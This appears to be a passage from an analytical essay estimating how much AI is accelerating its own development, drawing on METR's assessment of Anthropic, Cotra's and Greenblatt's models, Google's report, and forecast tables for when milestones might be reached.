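The third possibility is that AI speeds up its own development. Developers already use it to write the code for experiments, run them and analyse the results. If this gives them a better model sooner, that model can help more with the next one.

This feedback is weaker if researchers mostly wait for computers to finish experiments. A simple model treats the speed of research as a product of labour and the compute for experiments:

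speed of research = labour^a × experiment compute^(1 − a)

Labour includes the work of people and AI. The value of *a* is between 0 and 1, and is higher when labour matters more. The table shows the effect of adding labour while the compute for experiments stays the same.

| a | Increase in labour needed to double the speed of research | Speed of research with ten times the labour |
|---|---|---|
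| 0.8 | 2.4-fold | 6.3-fold |
| 0.55 | 3.5-fold | 3.5-fold |
| 0.5 | 4-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 0.3 | 10-fold | 2-fold |

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research uses 0.55. In a July note, METR (2026) gave a similar guess, that overall research would go twice as fast once researchers worked about 3.5 times as fast.

The formula is too optimistic at the extreme, because it allows unlimited labour to produce unlimited progress on a single computer. Real researchers would eventually run out of useful things to do while they waited for results. But they can use extra labour to save compute, by catching bugs before a run starts or designing smaller experiments that answer the same question.

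Researchers also tend to make the easiest discoveries first, so each new improvement takes more work than the last. Before AI helped much, companies made up for this by hiring more people and buying more compute. When research goes twice as fast, it uses up the easy ideas twice as fast, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Progress speeds up further only if AI's contribution grows faster than new ideas get harder to find.

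Cotra used this reasoning to estimate how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers if it has doubled the company's overall rate of progress. That progress comes from both larger training runs and better methods. If the two had contributed equally and growth in training compute did not speed up, progress in methods would have to triple for the total to double. With a at 0.5, tripling it takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range was four to nine times, which she raised to about ten because researchers had already found the easier ideas.

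Her figure is close to the researchers' own estimates. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, on average. This agreement is weak support for her figure, because the staff voted with emoji on the company's chat system and people can misjudge their own speed. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial believed that AI had made them faster when it had made them slower.

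### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence that the feedback has begun comes from METR, whose staff examined Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. Most of the team concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

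METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, though other factors had probably mattered when it began in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, and mostly helped people do more. One researcher said colleagues used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, but now tried far more ideas.

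Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. The redacted material includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks. Readers can see that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, but without this material they cannot check why METR attributes most of this speedup to AI or why it found no bottleneck holding progress back. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) also reports the finding about bottlenecks.

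The public evidence would support a smaller effect. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. The index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make Anthropic's recent progress look too fast. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks, in which case the lower ratio is misleading.

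Anthropic publicly understated how fast it was improving, even though a company preparing to sell shares might be expected to exaggerate. In August, it said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. In a private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and conceded that the true figure might be higher. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's staff thought that the models of mid-July had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

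Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepted that AI had sped up Anthropic's researchers but attributed less than half of the acceleration to it. Faster researchers want to run more experiments, so a company has good reason to buy them more compute. If labour and experiment compute both double, research goes twice as fast, and in Greenblatt's formula labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%. METR's finding about training compute does not rule this out, because experiments are separate from the final training run.

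Copies of a better model can supply more labour as soon as the model exists, but running more experiments requires more chips. If Tadepalli is right, progress at Anthropic can keep accelerating only while the company's research compute grows quickly, and the supply of chips and money limits that growth.

Few forecasters had expected such a large effect so early. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts gave a median probability of 20%, and superforecasters 8%, that the growth of effective compute would accelerate threefold by 2029. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Greenblatt had written in April, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, that he would substantially shorten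 his timelines if he learned that AI was helping researchers much more than he thought.

Progress can double in speed once without continuing to accelerate. In April, Epoch AI tested for acceleration by fitting eight kinds of curve to earlier results and checking how well each predicted later ones. On the three measures that had sped up, the best choice overall was a pair of straight lines, with a steeper one for reasoning models than for other models, which is consistent with a single increase in the rate. But several curves that steepen continuously also did well on individual measures, and the test came before most of the progress that METR examined. A year of faster progress at one company is not enough to show whether the rate is still rising.

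### Google's steady trend

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Argon scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

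Google DeepMind chief Koray Kavukcuoglu said on 29 November that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He did not claim that the process ran without people, according to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026).

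Both statements could be true. Google released Argon and three other Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, so Kavukcuoglu was talking about work that the October report did not cover. AI can also help a company release models more often without making its best model improve faster. But an interview remark is weaker evidence than a measured trend, and Google's trend was steady as of October. A forecast of when the first company will reach a milestone can reasonably use Anthropic's faster rate, but a forecast for the whole industry needs a lower one.

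### Rates and thresholds

How strictly a milestone is defined can change its forecast date as much as the rate of progress can. Cotra thought a stricter definition could double or triple a short forecast. At the present rate of progress, that would move a milestone from four years away to eight or twelve.

| Rate of progress from the end of 2026 | Four years away at today's rate | Eight years away | Twelve years away |
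|---|---|---|---|
| Half of today's | end of 2034 | end of 2042 | end of 2050 |
| Same as today's | end of 2030 | end of 2034 | end of 2038 |
| Twice today's | end of 2028 | end of 2030 | end of 2032 |
| Today's in 2027, then doubling every year | March 2029 | February 2030 | August 2030 |

In the first column, the dates for half and twice today's rate are six years apart. At today's rate, the dates for the loosest and strictest definitions are eight years apart. That gap grows to 16 years if progress slows, and shrinks to less than a year and a half if the rate doubles every year. Disagreement about what counts as transformative AI therefore prevents people from agreeing on a date if they expect a slowdown, but not if they expect strong feedback.

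The last row becomes hard to believe towards the end, because it requires eight years of progress at today's rate in 2030 alone. If compute for experiments grew only 2.5-fold a year, labour and better methods would have to supply nearly all of the increase.
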